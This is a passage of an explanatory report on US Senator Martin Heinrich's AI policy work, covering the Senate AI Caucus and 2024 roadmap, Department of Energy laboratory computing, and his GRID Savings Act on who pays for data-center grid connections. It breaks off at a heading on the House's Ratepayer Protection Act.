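# Martin Heinrich's Work on AI and Energy Policy in the US Senate

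## The Senate AI Caucus, the working group and the 2024 roadmap

Martin Heinrich is a Democratic US senator from New Mexico. He trained as a mechanical engineer, entered the Senate in 2013 and began working on AI law in 2019, when few of his colleagues paid it much attention. He has been the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee since January 2025. His work on AI and energy overlaps more than it once did, because AI data centers use a lot of electricity and the Department of Energy runs some of the largest computers open to public researchers.

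New Mexico is home to Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories. Heinrich told the Albuquerque Journal, in *New Mexico's senior senator secures leadership appointment*, that the national laboratories were particularly important for getting the benefits of AI while limiting its risks. He also said that AI was causing the first significant growth in electricity demand since the air-conditioning boom of the 1980s, and that ordinary customers should not end up paying for it.

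### The Energy Committee and its ranking member

The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (the Energy Committee) writes legislation on national energy policy and energy research. It oversees the US Department of Energy (DOE), which funds 17 national laboratories, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales. Much of its other work concerns public lands. However, the Armed Services Committee oversees DOE's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, according to the AIP's *Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee* page. That agency includes Los Alamos and Sandia, the national laboratories based in Heinrich's home state of New Mexico.

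Heinrich has sat on the Energy Committee since 2013. He became its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, after Republicans won the Senate in 2024 and the chairman, Joe Manchin, retired (Morée, 2024, *Heinrich named ranking member of Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee*). Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, became chair.

As ranking member of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Heinrich has a few procedural powers, but Lee, the chairman, calls the meetings. Under the committee's rules, any member can put a bill on the agenda of the next business meeting by asking in writing a week ahead. The bill then needs a majority, which the Republicans have. Heinrich has more influence over investigations. Lee needs either Heinrich's agreement or a majority of the committee to open one or issue a subpoena, though Heinrich can do neither without Lee. Heinrich can,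 on his own, order a preliminary inquiry or require witnesses at a hearing to testify under oath.

Senate rules also give the minority at least one day of a hearing for witnesses of its choosing if most minority members ask, although the chairman still picks the date and place. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015) notes that senators rarely invoke the rule, because majorities usually agree to invite the minority's witnesses. To get a bill passed, however, a ranking member needs Republican partners. Heinrich had worked with Lee before, on a law easing the cleanup of abandoned mines and on geothermal drilling.

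### The AI Caucus

Heinrich's AI work also began with a Republican partner, Rob Portman of Ohio. Heinrich announced the bipartisan Senate AI Caucus, which the two had founded, at an Armed Services subcommittee meeting on March 12, 2019 (Senator Martin Heinrich's office, *Heinrich Announces Launch Of Artificial Intelligence Caucus In The U.S. Senate*, 2019). A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. It has no jurisdiction, cannot vote a bill out to the full Senate and controls no money. This one aimed to connect senators and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch, as MeriTalk's *Senators Launch Bipartisan AI Caucus* reported at the time. Democrats Brian Schatz and Gary Peters and Republicans Cory Gardner and Joni Ernst joined at the start.

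Portman left the Senate in January 2023, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, took over as co-chair. Heinrich said in TIME's *Martin Heinrich* (2024) that once tools like ChatGPT reached the public, fellow legislators began asking him for meetings to find out what the caucus was and what they needed to know.

The Senate AI Caucus, on its page *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, counts 15 of its bills as enacted since 2019, though a caucus cannot pass bills and the credit belongs to the members who sponsored them. The examples it lists all became law as part of two huge statutes from the 2020 session, the annual defense authorization and a year-end spending act. They include the first rules for the government's own use of AI, a yearly Homeland Security report on deepfakes, AI training for the military, and Heinrich's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which concerned federal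 research. The successful method was to attach small, agreed measures to bills that Congress had to pass, and a more ambitious attempt followed in 2023.

### The working group and the nine forums

Majority Leader Chuck Schumer met with Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, in May 2023 to plan comprehensive AI legislation, the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The four senators became the AI Working Group. Schumer's model was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a large bipartisan semiconductor and research law that he and Young had built. WFDD reported that Schumer already had an outline under which independent experts would review and test AI systems before public release and users could see the results. Heinrich described a more modest first task, raising the whole Senate's understanding of AI before deciding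 how to respond.

The four met every couple of weeks from June. They held three briefings for senators that summer, the last one classified, and then nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. The senators moderated while experts talked to one another in front of whichever colleagues came. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) names the more than 150 participants and summarizes each session.

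| Date (2023) | Subject | Names listed | From the senators' summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 13 | Inaugural forum | 31 | All agreed that government should foster innovation and set guardrails |
| Oct. 24 | Innovation | 21 | All backed federal research spending rising to $32 billion a year |
| Nov. 1 | Workforce | 15 | Speed and scale of job effects uncertain; many urged training now |
| Nov. 1 | High-impact uses | 16 | Effects in areas such as lending and housing already happening |
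| Nov. 8 | Elections | 18 | Deepfakes a threat; watermarks and voter education among the remedies |
| Nov. 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | Opaque models make it hard to say who is at fault |
| Nov. 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Much discussion of labeling AI-made content |
| Dec. 6 | Risks | 17 | Wide disagreement on catastrophic risk; most wanted more research |
| Dec. 6 | National security | 21 | The US must stay ahead of its adversaries |

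The first forum drew the most attention. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, along with more than 60 senators. Schumer recounted in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that everyone raised their hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had his own regulatory proposal, told reporters that executives support regulation as a concept but balk at specifics, according to Communications Daily (2023).

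After the first forum, Heinrich praised a nuanced discussion that had not split along "dogmatic or partisan lines", according to his office's *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*. He was more specific in November, when he called for guardrails to protect intellectual property and ensure that creative workers are paid fairly, with AI serving as their tool and not their replacement. On transparency, he said that people deserve to know when AI is making decisions about them, and that for high-risk uses someone has to understand in detail how the system works and how to correct its errors. But many of the most successful AI designs are too complicated for humans to understand, he said in his office's *Heinrich Convenes AI Insight Forums On Transparency And Intellectual Property*. He proposed research into tools that help people interpret the decisions of existing systems,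 and into alternative designs that are easier to interpret or control from the start.

The December session on risk had the widest spread of opinion. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent computer scientists who warn of catastrophic outcomes, appeared alongside Andrew Ng and the investor Martin Casado, who are far more optimistic. Several participants argued that work on present harms would also build the institutions needed to address later ones.

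### What the roadmap asked for

The four senators published their 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024. It is not a bill, and nearly every item "encourages" a Senate committee to consider, explore or develop something.

The roadmap called on Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and development as soon as possible, and to use emergency appropriations to close the gap in the meantime. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that reported to Congress in 2021 and proposed $8 billion for fiscal year 2024, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission and took part in the first and last forums. Schumer said a similar sum could go to defense.

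DOE appears throughout the roadmap's spending proposals. The roadmap calls for including DOE in a cross-government research program and for closing funding gaps in accounts authorized by the CHIPS and Science Act, including advanced computing at the national laboratories and DOE's microelectronics work. It supports a joint facility where DOE and the federal standards agency would use AI and automated laboratories to find new materials. For defense, it proposes testbeds and model-evaluation tools at the nuclear weapons agency. It also endorses the CREATE AI Act, Heinrich's bill to give researchers shared public computing. Finally, it recommends that committees determine when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, perhaps in the way DOE treats nuclear weapons data.

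The roadmap contains little about the electricity that AI consumes. It suggests that the Energy Information Administration, DOE's statistics office, add data centers to its regular voluntary surveys. Its national security chapter encourages committees to address AI's rising energy demand so that the country can compete with China and "keep energy costs down". The roadmap does not cover who should pay for new power lines or how to build them faster, the issues that became Heinrich's main AI-related work two years later.

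The roadmap's safety passages are also softer than the outline Schumer was circulating in May 2023, which called for independent experts to test systems before release. The roadmap encourages companies to test their own systems and not to release any that fall short of industry standards. It asks committees to work out which circumstances would justify requiring an evaluation before release.

### The critics and the reply

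Technology companies were pleased with the roadmap. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promised to help implement it, and BSA, a software trade group, welcomed its focus on innovation. The day after the roadmap's publication, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) documented mostly hostile responses from civil society.

Part of the anger was about the forums' format. The public and the press could not attend, and senators could not question the executives directly at the first forum. Elizabeth Warren complained that her colleagues just sat there, according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023). Heinrich and Rounds had defended the format on the eve of that forum. In The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely* (2023), Rounds said the aim was to get participants to share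 as much as possible in a limited time, and Heinrich said lawmakers needed information directly from the people building the technology. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that drained momentum from regulation.

Industry dominated the first forum, where 17 of the 31 people listed worked for technology companies or had run one, and three more represented trade associations. The later lists are more balanced. Union officials outnumbered company executives five to four at the workforce forum. Five days after the roadmap came out, EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates issued a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. It concedes that academics and labor groups took part but argues that the process marginalized their interests. Attendance lists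 cannot settle that question. The roadmap's text is better evidence, and on civil rights it supports the critics. In the passage on discrimination, the working group acknowledged that "some have concerns" about disparate impact and asked committees to explore the matter, while it made itemized requests for support for semiconductor research and military logistics.

The complaint that the roadmap lacks binding rules is the hardest to dispute. Kak and Myers West wrote that a long list of proposals is no substitute for enforceable law. Rumman Chowdhury, who had briefed the senators at the first forum, described the roadmap in Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) as a guidance document, not regulation or legislation. Libertarians disliked it for other reasons. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024) called it a wish list and objected to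 the $32 billion attached. No recommendation deals with extinction by name, but the introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios" and the appendix records the argument over existential risk, so Roll Call overstated the omission when it reported that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks.

The working group replied that it had never meant to write the law itself. Schumer said its work would "supplement, not supplant" that of the committees, and Heinrich and Rounds had made a similar argument before the first forum, saying that each committee knows its own field. This approach makes sense because AI affects banking, medicine, elections and weapons, and no single Senate committee covers them all. Schumer could also point to the Rules Committee, which was voting on three bills about AI in elections the day the roadmap came out. But this defense depends on the committees completing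 the legislation.

### What became law

Heinrich predicted in September 2023 that a package could pass the following year, but none did. By November 2024, committees in both chambers had approved bills to formally authorize the government's AI Safety Institute. An analyst told Roll Call that the $32 billion would be a tough sell under Republicans who wanted to cut spending (*Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour*, 2024). The Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the institute bills, the election bills or the CREATE AI Act, and without appropriating the $32 billion. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so their sponsors had to start again.

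One item on the list did become law. The roadmap had supported considering legislation against nonconsensual intimate images and harmful deepfakes, and in May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such intimate images, including AI-made ones, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. Its lead sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were not members of the working group.

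Heinrich went back to narrower bills with Republican partners. He and Rounds reintroduced the MedShield Act, which would have the health department use AI to detect pathogens and speed up the development and manufacture of vaccines (Senator Martin Heinrich's office, *Heinrich Reintroduces Legislation to Leverage AI For Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, 2025). He also joined Rounds, Thom Tillis and Andy Kim on a bill that would let banks and other regulated firms test AI projects in supervised "innovation labs" at seven financial regulators (Senator Martin Heinrich's office, *Heinrich, Rounds, Tillis, Kim Reintroduce Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services*).

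## AI research capacity at the Department of Energy and the national laboratories

Heinrich's first AI bill, in 2019, was about research, and most of its money would have gone to DOE. DOE has a role in AI research because it runs the nuclear weapons program, which has relied on computer modeling since the Manhattan Project in the 1940s. Joe Manchin, then chairman of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, told a September 2024 hearing that DOE's laboratories operated the two fastest supercomputers in the world, according to the committee's transcript, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025).

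Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts the combined capacity of DOE's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaflops, or 4 billion trillion operations a second, using about 230 megawatts. The figure counts low-precision arithmetic, the faster, less exact kind that AI models use. Physics simulations usually need higher precision, at which the same machines do far fewer operations per second.

DOE also has data that is hard to find elsewhere. The findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a U.S. Senate bill written by supporters of the laboratories, list 34 research facilities that produce large amounts of open scientific data, more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the nuclear agency's weapons records. Much of the weapons data is classified, so a commercial AI company cannot freely collect it to train a model.

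Los Alamos and Sandia do much of this classified work. Their parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), uses simulation to maintain the nuclear stockpile. Los Alamos makes plutonium cores for warheads, and Sandia operates the Z machine, which private fusion companies hope to build on. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects in DOE's current AI program, on subjects including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

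Heinrich represents the state that hosts both laboratories, so federal money for AI there can mean jobs for his constituents. In April 2026 he told NNSA officials that he was proud to have helped increase the budget and workforce at Los Alamos, according to his office's *Heinrich Presses NNSA Administrators on Los Alamos Housing Supply* (2026). He also has a say in the NNSA's budget as a member of the Appropriations Committee.

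### The 2019 bill and what Congress kept

Heinrich and Portman introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in May 2019. Defense Daily's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Looks To Invest $2.2 Billion In AI* described it as the first legislation to come out of their new caucus. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019) shows where the $2.2 billion over five years comes from:

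| Agency | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| DOE | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| National Science Foundation, for up to five centers | $100 million | $500 million |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $40 million | $200 million |

DOE would have received just over two-thirds of the total. These were authorizations, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a later spending bill.

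DOE could have used its share to set up as many as five AI research centers. Universities, nonprofits, state and local governments and national laboratories would have competed for the grants, but at least one grant had to go to an NNSA weapons laboratory outside the normal competition. That rule favored New Mexico. Each center would have run for five years, with a possible five-year extension, and would have given researchers from universities, laboratories and industry access to computing.

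Heinrich said at a Politico event that the United States could not compete with China "on a raw dollars point of view" but was much better at coordinating government and private work, MeriTalk reported. The bill would accordingly have set up a national coordination office and made the energy secretary a co-chair of a committee of federal agencies.

A modified version of Heinrich's bill became law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, alongside the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and kept DOE's research program. The U.S. Code's *Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program* requires the energy secretary to run a "cross-cutting" program to advance AI. *CIV*, a summary of that provision, describes work on large simulations, experimental data and energy control systems, and says the national laboratories are expected to make high-performance computing available.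 It mentions no DOE centers and no grant reserved for a weapons laboratory. The 2020 law did establish AI research institutes at universities, which resemble the National Science Foundation centers in Heinrich's bill.

### The CREATE AI Act

Heinrich introduced his next major research bill, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023 with Young, Rounds and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. It would establish in law the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared public pool of computing, data and tools. Anna Eshoo, the California Democrat who led the House version, argued that only a few large technology companies had the computing power that AI research requires (Los Alamos Daily Post's *Heinrich, Young, Booker, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Expand Access* (2023)).

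NAIRR would be open to researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits and federally funded agencies. It would give them computing resources with open-source software, a programming interface for running experiments on existing AI models, curated datasets, training, and technical support. They would also get access to testbeds for evaluating AI systems, including a joint project with the federal standards agency.

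The design for a national AI research resource came largely from outside the Senate. The National Security Commission on AI recommended creating one, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence developed the idea. Heinrich then worked to establish a federal task force, which published a plan in January 2023 for building, governing and paying for the resource. The CREATE AI Act follows many of the task force's recommendations.

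The National Science Foundation has led a pilot of NAIRR since January 2024, with DOE among the participating agencies. The Commerce Committee approved the NAIRR bill in the last Congress. Heinrich also included $30 million for NAIRR in the fiscal 2025 spending bill for commerce, justice and science agencies, according to his office's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. That is a tenth of what his 2019 bill would have authorized for DOE each year.

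The four senators have reintroduced the bill in the current Congress, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, have introduced a companion bill in the House. Rounds now presents the Senate bill as a way to meet the goals of President Trump's AI Action Plan. The bill will expire a second time if it does not pass by early January 2027.

### Bigger plans for the laboratories

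In July 2024 Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed a much larger role for DOE than Heinrich had in 2019. Their Department of Energy AI Act would have created the Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) program. The original text called for at least eight AI centers at national laboratories, each receiving at least $30 million a year, and a program to evaluate and reduce AI security risks. According to *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024), the bill would have provided $2.4 billion a year. Heinrich's 2019 bill offered less than that for all agencies over five years.

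Heinrich sat on the committee that handled the bill, but Manchin and Murkowski wrote it. The committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on November 21, 2024. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists no later action, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

Heinrich and Rounds started the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) the following year. The initiative, which is not a law, aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, from Heinrich's office, describes the plan's five parts: data, computing, AI, collaboration and faster approval processes. It compares the investment needed to the interstate highway system. It also calls for giving US researchers access to the world's largest supply of advanced computing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have endorsed the project, as have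 many universities, including several in New Mexico.

The senators asked the public for proposals in May 2025, and some of the responses questioned whether speed was the right target. In the *Science* editorial *Ten times faster is not 10 times better*, Nelson (2025) found hope in a bipartisan science initiative at a time of federal cuts, but warned that acceleration alone would worsen old weaknesses in how the country innovates. In Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a group of academic researchers praised the senators for asking how to measure scientific progress and where its bottlenecks are. Both are practical problems for a project with a tenfold target, which can't be assessed without an agreed measure of progress.

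Rounds introduced ASAP's first bill, the Homestake AI Act, in July 2026 with Heinrich as a cosponsor. The bill is modest in scale. It would set up a DOE pilot program to collect and sequence genetic material from unusual places, such as extreme environments and sites at risk of destruction, for use in AI-assisted medical research (Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026)).

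### The Genesis Mission and the laboratory budgets

President Trump had meanwhile created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put DOE at its center. It aims to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, AI systems and instruments and to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches Historic Genesis Mission to Drive AI-Powered Scientific Revolution*. This target is much more modest than ASAP's, but Genesis has more support. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies, and DOE counted 297 projects in the first year in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

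Heinrich has welcomed the program. At the April 2026 hearing with NNSA officials, he highlighted its importance and said Sandia was excited about how it could help with hard engineering problems. He disagrees with the administration over the rest of DOE's budget.

He first made that argument at length in June 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the fiscal 2026 request before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Wright had called AI the Manhattan Project of our time. Heinrich replied that the request would cut DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research, by 14 percent, and ARPA-E, its agency for high-risk energy technology, by 57 percent. He said much of DOE's AI research took place there. The day before, the national laboratories had told him that they stood to lose $2.75 billion, an 11 percent cut from 2024, and more than 7,700 jobs. He also condemned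 the firing of 2,000 DOE employees that year, including hundreds at the NNSA, a decision DOE partly reversed, according to the committee's *Heinrich Slams Trump Energy Department Budget Request and Mismanagement* (2025).

Wright answered that the $2.75 billion was an estimate because DOE had not yet divided the money among individual laboratories. He said the government was spending $1.30 for every dollar it collected in tax and had to save somewhere, though he was "very open" to a larger laboratory budget. Heinrich said engineers at Sandia, in his home state, had told him that the cuts would affect computing, fusion and advanced materials. *DOE Secretary Defends Cuts to National Labs while Suggesting Future Boost* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Murkowski raised similar worries about losing staff who would be hard to replace.

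The 2027 budget request again proposed cutting research funding, by 15 percent at the Office of Science and 43 percent at ARPA-E, according to his office's *Heinrich to Secretary Wright* (2026). But it also proposed raising the NNSA's budget by 12 percent, to $32.8 billion, while cutting the rest of DOE by 11 percent (Hill Heat's *Budget Hearing* (2026)). Because the NNSA runs Los Alamos and Sandia, this increase makes it harder to dismiss Heinrich's objections to the request as a defense of home-state jobs.

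Heinrich's claim that the administration is shortchanging AI needs qualification. The 2027 request would cut the Office of Science's computing program by only about 1 percent, from $1.12 billion to $1.10 billion, and the House spending bill would raise its funding to $1.18 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The request would cut the sciences that would use the computers more deeply, including a 54 percent cut to DOE's biological and environmental research program.

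According to AIP, Wright told a House hearing that Genesis does not take money from research programs, because its AI tools serve every scientific field. Zhang (2026) noted in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads Genesis, has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Even if both are right about where the money comes from, Heinrich has a point, because an AI tool for biology is less useful to a biology program that has lost half its budget.

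### Public computing beside private spending

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that public AI computing is tiny compared with private AI computing. The largest technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers. Wright (2026) testified to the House science committee that the 2027 request for AI supercomputers at Argonne, in Illinois, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was $1.2 billion.

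All of DOE's supercomputers together use about 230 megawatts, roughly one and a half times the 150 megawatts at which Heinrich's 2026 bill on grid connections treats a single customer as a large load. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), Gil described American research and development as a trillion-dollar-a-year enterprise. The $5 billion committed to Genesis would be half a percent of that even if agencies spent it all in one year.

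If the aim is to train general-purpose models that rival those of the leading companies, this objection is very strong. The 2024 DOE bill came close to that aim when it called for "best-in-class AI foundation models". Even $2.4 billion a year would have been a small budget for training such models.

The case for AI research at the laboratories is stronger for work that companies have little reason to do. Manchin argued at the 2024 hearing that private progress did not replace government research in areas such as nuclear security and genomics, which had no established commercial market yet. A laboratory can also adapt an existing model to its own data, which costs far less than training a new one. Gil wants new AI supercomputers to complement DOE's high-precision simulation machines, a combination that suits weapons and fusion research better than the work of a chatbot company.

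NAIRR is harder to defend at its proposed size. Booker said it would ensure that AI research "isn't shaped only by a small number of large companies". A $30 million appropriation, shared among researchers across the country, could fund useful academic studies and independent tests of AI systems but would do little to change who builds the most capable models.

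## Who pays to connect data centers: the GRID Savings Act

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centers use about 4.5 percent of US electricity and could use 15.3 percent by 2030. Heinrich's office cites these estimates in its one-page case for the *GRID Savings Act*, his August 2026 bill. It adds that utilities expect demand to grow by 166 gigawatts by 2030. A few years ago, they forecast peak growth of only 24 gigawatts.

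Growth may fall short of these figures. The 15.3 percent is the laboratory's upper estimate, and utility forecasts can count the same project more than once, because a developer may ask several utilities for power before choosing a site. But bad forecasts are also part of the problem Heinrich wants to solve, because a utility that builds for a data center that never opens still has to recover the money from someone.

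### How the costs reach other customers

Connecting a large user to the grid is called interconnection. The utility studies whether its system can carry the extra power, works out what it needs to build, and signs a contract with the customer. Some equipment serves only that customer, such as a short line from its site to the nearest high-voltage substation. Other work, called a network upgrade, strengthens the shared system, for example by replacing a distant transformer that the new demand would overload.

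A utility normally pays for shared equipment upfront and recovers the cost over decades, plus a return for its investors, through the rates it charges all its customers. Households can therefore end up paying for part of an upgrade built only because of a data center. Latitude Media noted that large users have always paid for the electricity they consume but not necessarily for the upgrades they require, whereas the developer of a large power plant has to pay for upgrades and put up collateral.

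A data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. Like other customers, it pays transmission charges, which help cover the cost of existing lines. If its payments exceed the cost of serving it, other customers' rates can fall. They lose out when the upgrades are expensive, or when the data center uses less power than its owner promised or closes early. Rising demand can also push up the price of electricity itself, whoever pays for the wires.

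### DOE's directive, the pledge and FERC's orders

The Federal Power Act leaves sales to final customers to the states, which have historically handled large users' connections too. On October 23, 2025, DOE instructed FERC to write rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large loads to the transmission system, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). Energy Secretary Wright argued that FERC already had this authority. He also wanted faster connections for customers who agreed to cut their use when the grid was short of power. Lee and Heinrich followed with a joint letter in November 2025.

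In March 2026, seven of the biggest data center companies signed the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for their own power generation and transmission. By mid-September, more than 300 utilities, electric cooperatives, technology companies and others had signed. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, and it doesn't settle how a company would pay for an upgrade that many customers share.

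On June 18, 2026, FERC voted unanimously to send "show cause" orders to six regional grid operators, which run the transmission system across much of the country. Each operator had 60 days to defend its tariff, which sets the prices and conditions for using its lines, or propose changes. FERC did not write the general rule that DOE had requested because the commissioners decided, after reading hundreds of comments, that a rulemaking would be too inefficient. The orders themselves did not change any tariff or prescribe any rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

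Analysts told Bloomberg Law that this approach shielded FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). It was probably also faster than a rulemaking. But it left each region to propose its own answer and did not cover areas without a regional operator, such as most of the Southeast.

Heinrich and senators from both parties called the orders a good first step. He introduced his own bill on August 3, the deadline for grid operators to ask FERC for a delay of up to 90 days, according to McGuireWoods (2026).

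### What the bill requires

Heinrich argues that companies should pay for the expensive new facilities they make necessary. He wants the largest electricity users to follow the same basic rules that new power plants have followed for two decades, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026).

The *GRID Savings Act of 2026* applies to new or expanded nonresidential users with a peak demand of at least 150 megawatts. A company can't get below this threshold by generating its own power. If a 300-megawatt data center has a 200-megawatt gas plant on site, the bill still counts all 300 megawatts. This makes sense because the data center may need all 300 megawatts from the grid when the gas plant breaks down.

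Neighboring sites under common ownership count together toward the 150 megawatts if they share electric infrastructure, and so do later phases of the same project. However, all 150 must be connected through a single point of interconnection, so a company might try to split a campus between two connections. FERC would have to write the criteria for deciding such cases.

The bill would give FERC jurisdiction over connecting these users to interstate transmission lines. FERC would have one year to issue a final rule that applies to every transmission utility but allows for regional differences. A statute would settle whether FERC has this authority, which FERC avoided deciding in June, but it would also move regulatory power from the states to Washington. The bill would not affect pending FERC proceedings, so the regional reforms could continue while FERC wrote the national rule.

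Who pays depends on how the utility classifies each piece of equipment:

- Interconnection facilities join the customer's site to the network. The customer bears 100 percent of their cost.
- Direct assignment facilities are for the sole use or benefit of one customer, which again bears the full cost.
- Network upgrades expand or strengthen the shared transmission system. The customer pays for them but receives the money back as credits against its transmission charges.
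- Stand-alone network upgrades are a subset of network upgrades. Under FERC's rules for power plants, they are the ones a customer can build without disrupting the utility's daily operations. The bill does not give them a separate cost rule.

These labels could be worth tens of millions of dollars to a developer, so developers have an interest in calling as much equipment as possible a network upgrade. The bill requires a study to support each classification. It also requires that FERC and state regulators receive the classifications and costs, and they could then challenge a classification that is too generous to the developer.

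Customers would also have to provide financial security, such as a deposit or bank guarantee, to cover unrecovered costs if a project fails to proceed or perform. This would protect other ratepayers against a default but would not change the final division of costs. FERC's rule would have to protect those ratepayers from the cost of "speculative or duplicative requests" as well.

In return, developers could build their own connection facilities and network upgrades, which may be quicker than waiting for the utility. They could also ask for service in phases, or accept limits on their power use in exchange for a connection that needs fewer upgrades. The utility would have to show them reasonable alternatives, with estimated costs and schedules.

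The bill also lets a large customer pay for all or part of a regional line that planners have already selected. In exchange, the customer gets a right to transmission service that the line makes possible. The contribution reduces other customers' share of the cost and can't influence whether planners select the line. Ratepayers could save a lot of money if companies want power soon enough to contribute, but no company has to.

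The bill exempts transmission within ERCOT, the grid that covers most of Texas. The exemption follows existing law, since ERCOT operates largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. But it leaves a big gap, because ERCOT has the country's largest pipeline of proposed large loads, according to Latitude Media.

### How far the bill protects ratepayers

A hypothetical data center with a peak demand of 300 megawatts needs $50 million of its own connection facilities and $100 million of network upgrades. Its ordinary transmission charges would be $20 million a year. This example excludes interest.

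The company pays $50 million for its connection facilities and never gets it back. It also pays $100 million upfront for the network upgrades. The utility then credits that $100 million against the company's transmission charges, so the company pays none of those charges in cash for five years. From the sixth year, it pays $20 million a year, like any other customer of its size.

| Cost | Paid at the start | Credited back | Not credited back |
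|---|---|---|---|
| Connection facilities | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| Network upgrades, if the site runs for five years or more | $100 million | $100 million | None |
| Network upgrades, if the site closes after three years | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |

In effect, the company has prepaid five years of transmission charges. During those years, the utility still has to cover the cost of its network, including the new upgrades, through the rates that everyone pays. Other ratepayers therefore help pay for the $100 million of upgrades that the data center made necessary.

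The bill protects ratepayers from much of the risk. Without it, the utility might spend the $100 million itself and have to recover the money from other customers if the data center never opened. Under the bill, the company puts up the money and gets it back only as it uses the network. If the data center closes after three years, leaving $40 million in credits unused, other customers don't have to cover that sum unless FERC's rule provides for a refund.

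Whether other ratepayers are better off over the long run depends on the cost of the upgrades. In this example, the company would owe $400 million in transmission charges over 20 years. After the credits, it would pay $300 million toward the shared network, which could easily leave other customers better off. But if the upgrades cost $500 million, the credits would last 25 years, and the company would pay nothing else toward the network in that time.

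Defenders of crediting usually argue that an upgraded network serves everyone, and that a customer who pays for the upgrade and then full transmission charges has paid twice. This argument is reasonable when the upgrade helps other users, and weaker when the upgrade is technically part of the shared system but has little value to anyone except the data center.

Some descriptions of the bill therefore overstate what it would do. Duyshart and Nober (2026), in *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation*, write that it would assign any costs of connecting large loads to the customer instead of ratepayers. That is true of the $50 million in the example but not of the $100 million. Heinrich was more careful in places in his own statement, saying that families and small businesses should not have to "fully subsidize" the infrastructure, which allows for them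 paying some of it.

### The House's Ratepayer Protection Act

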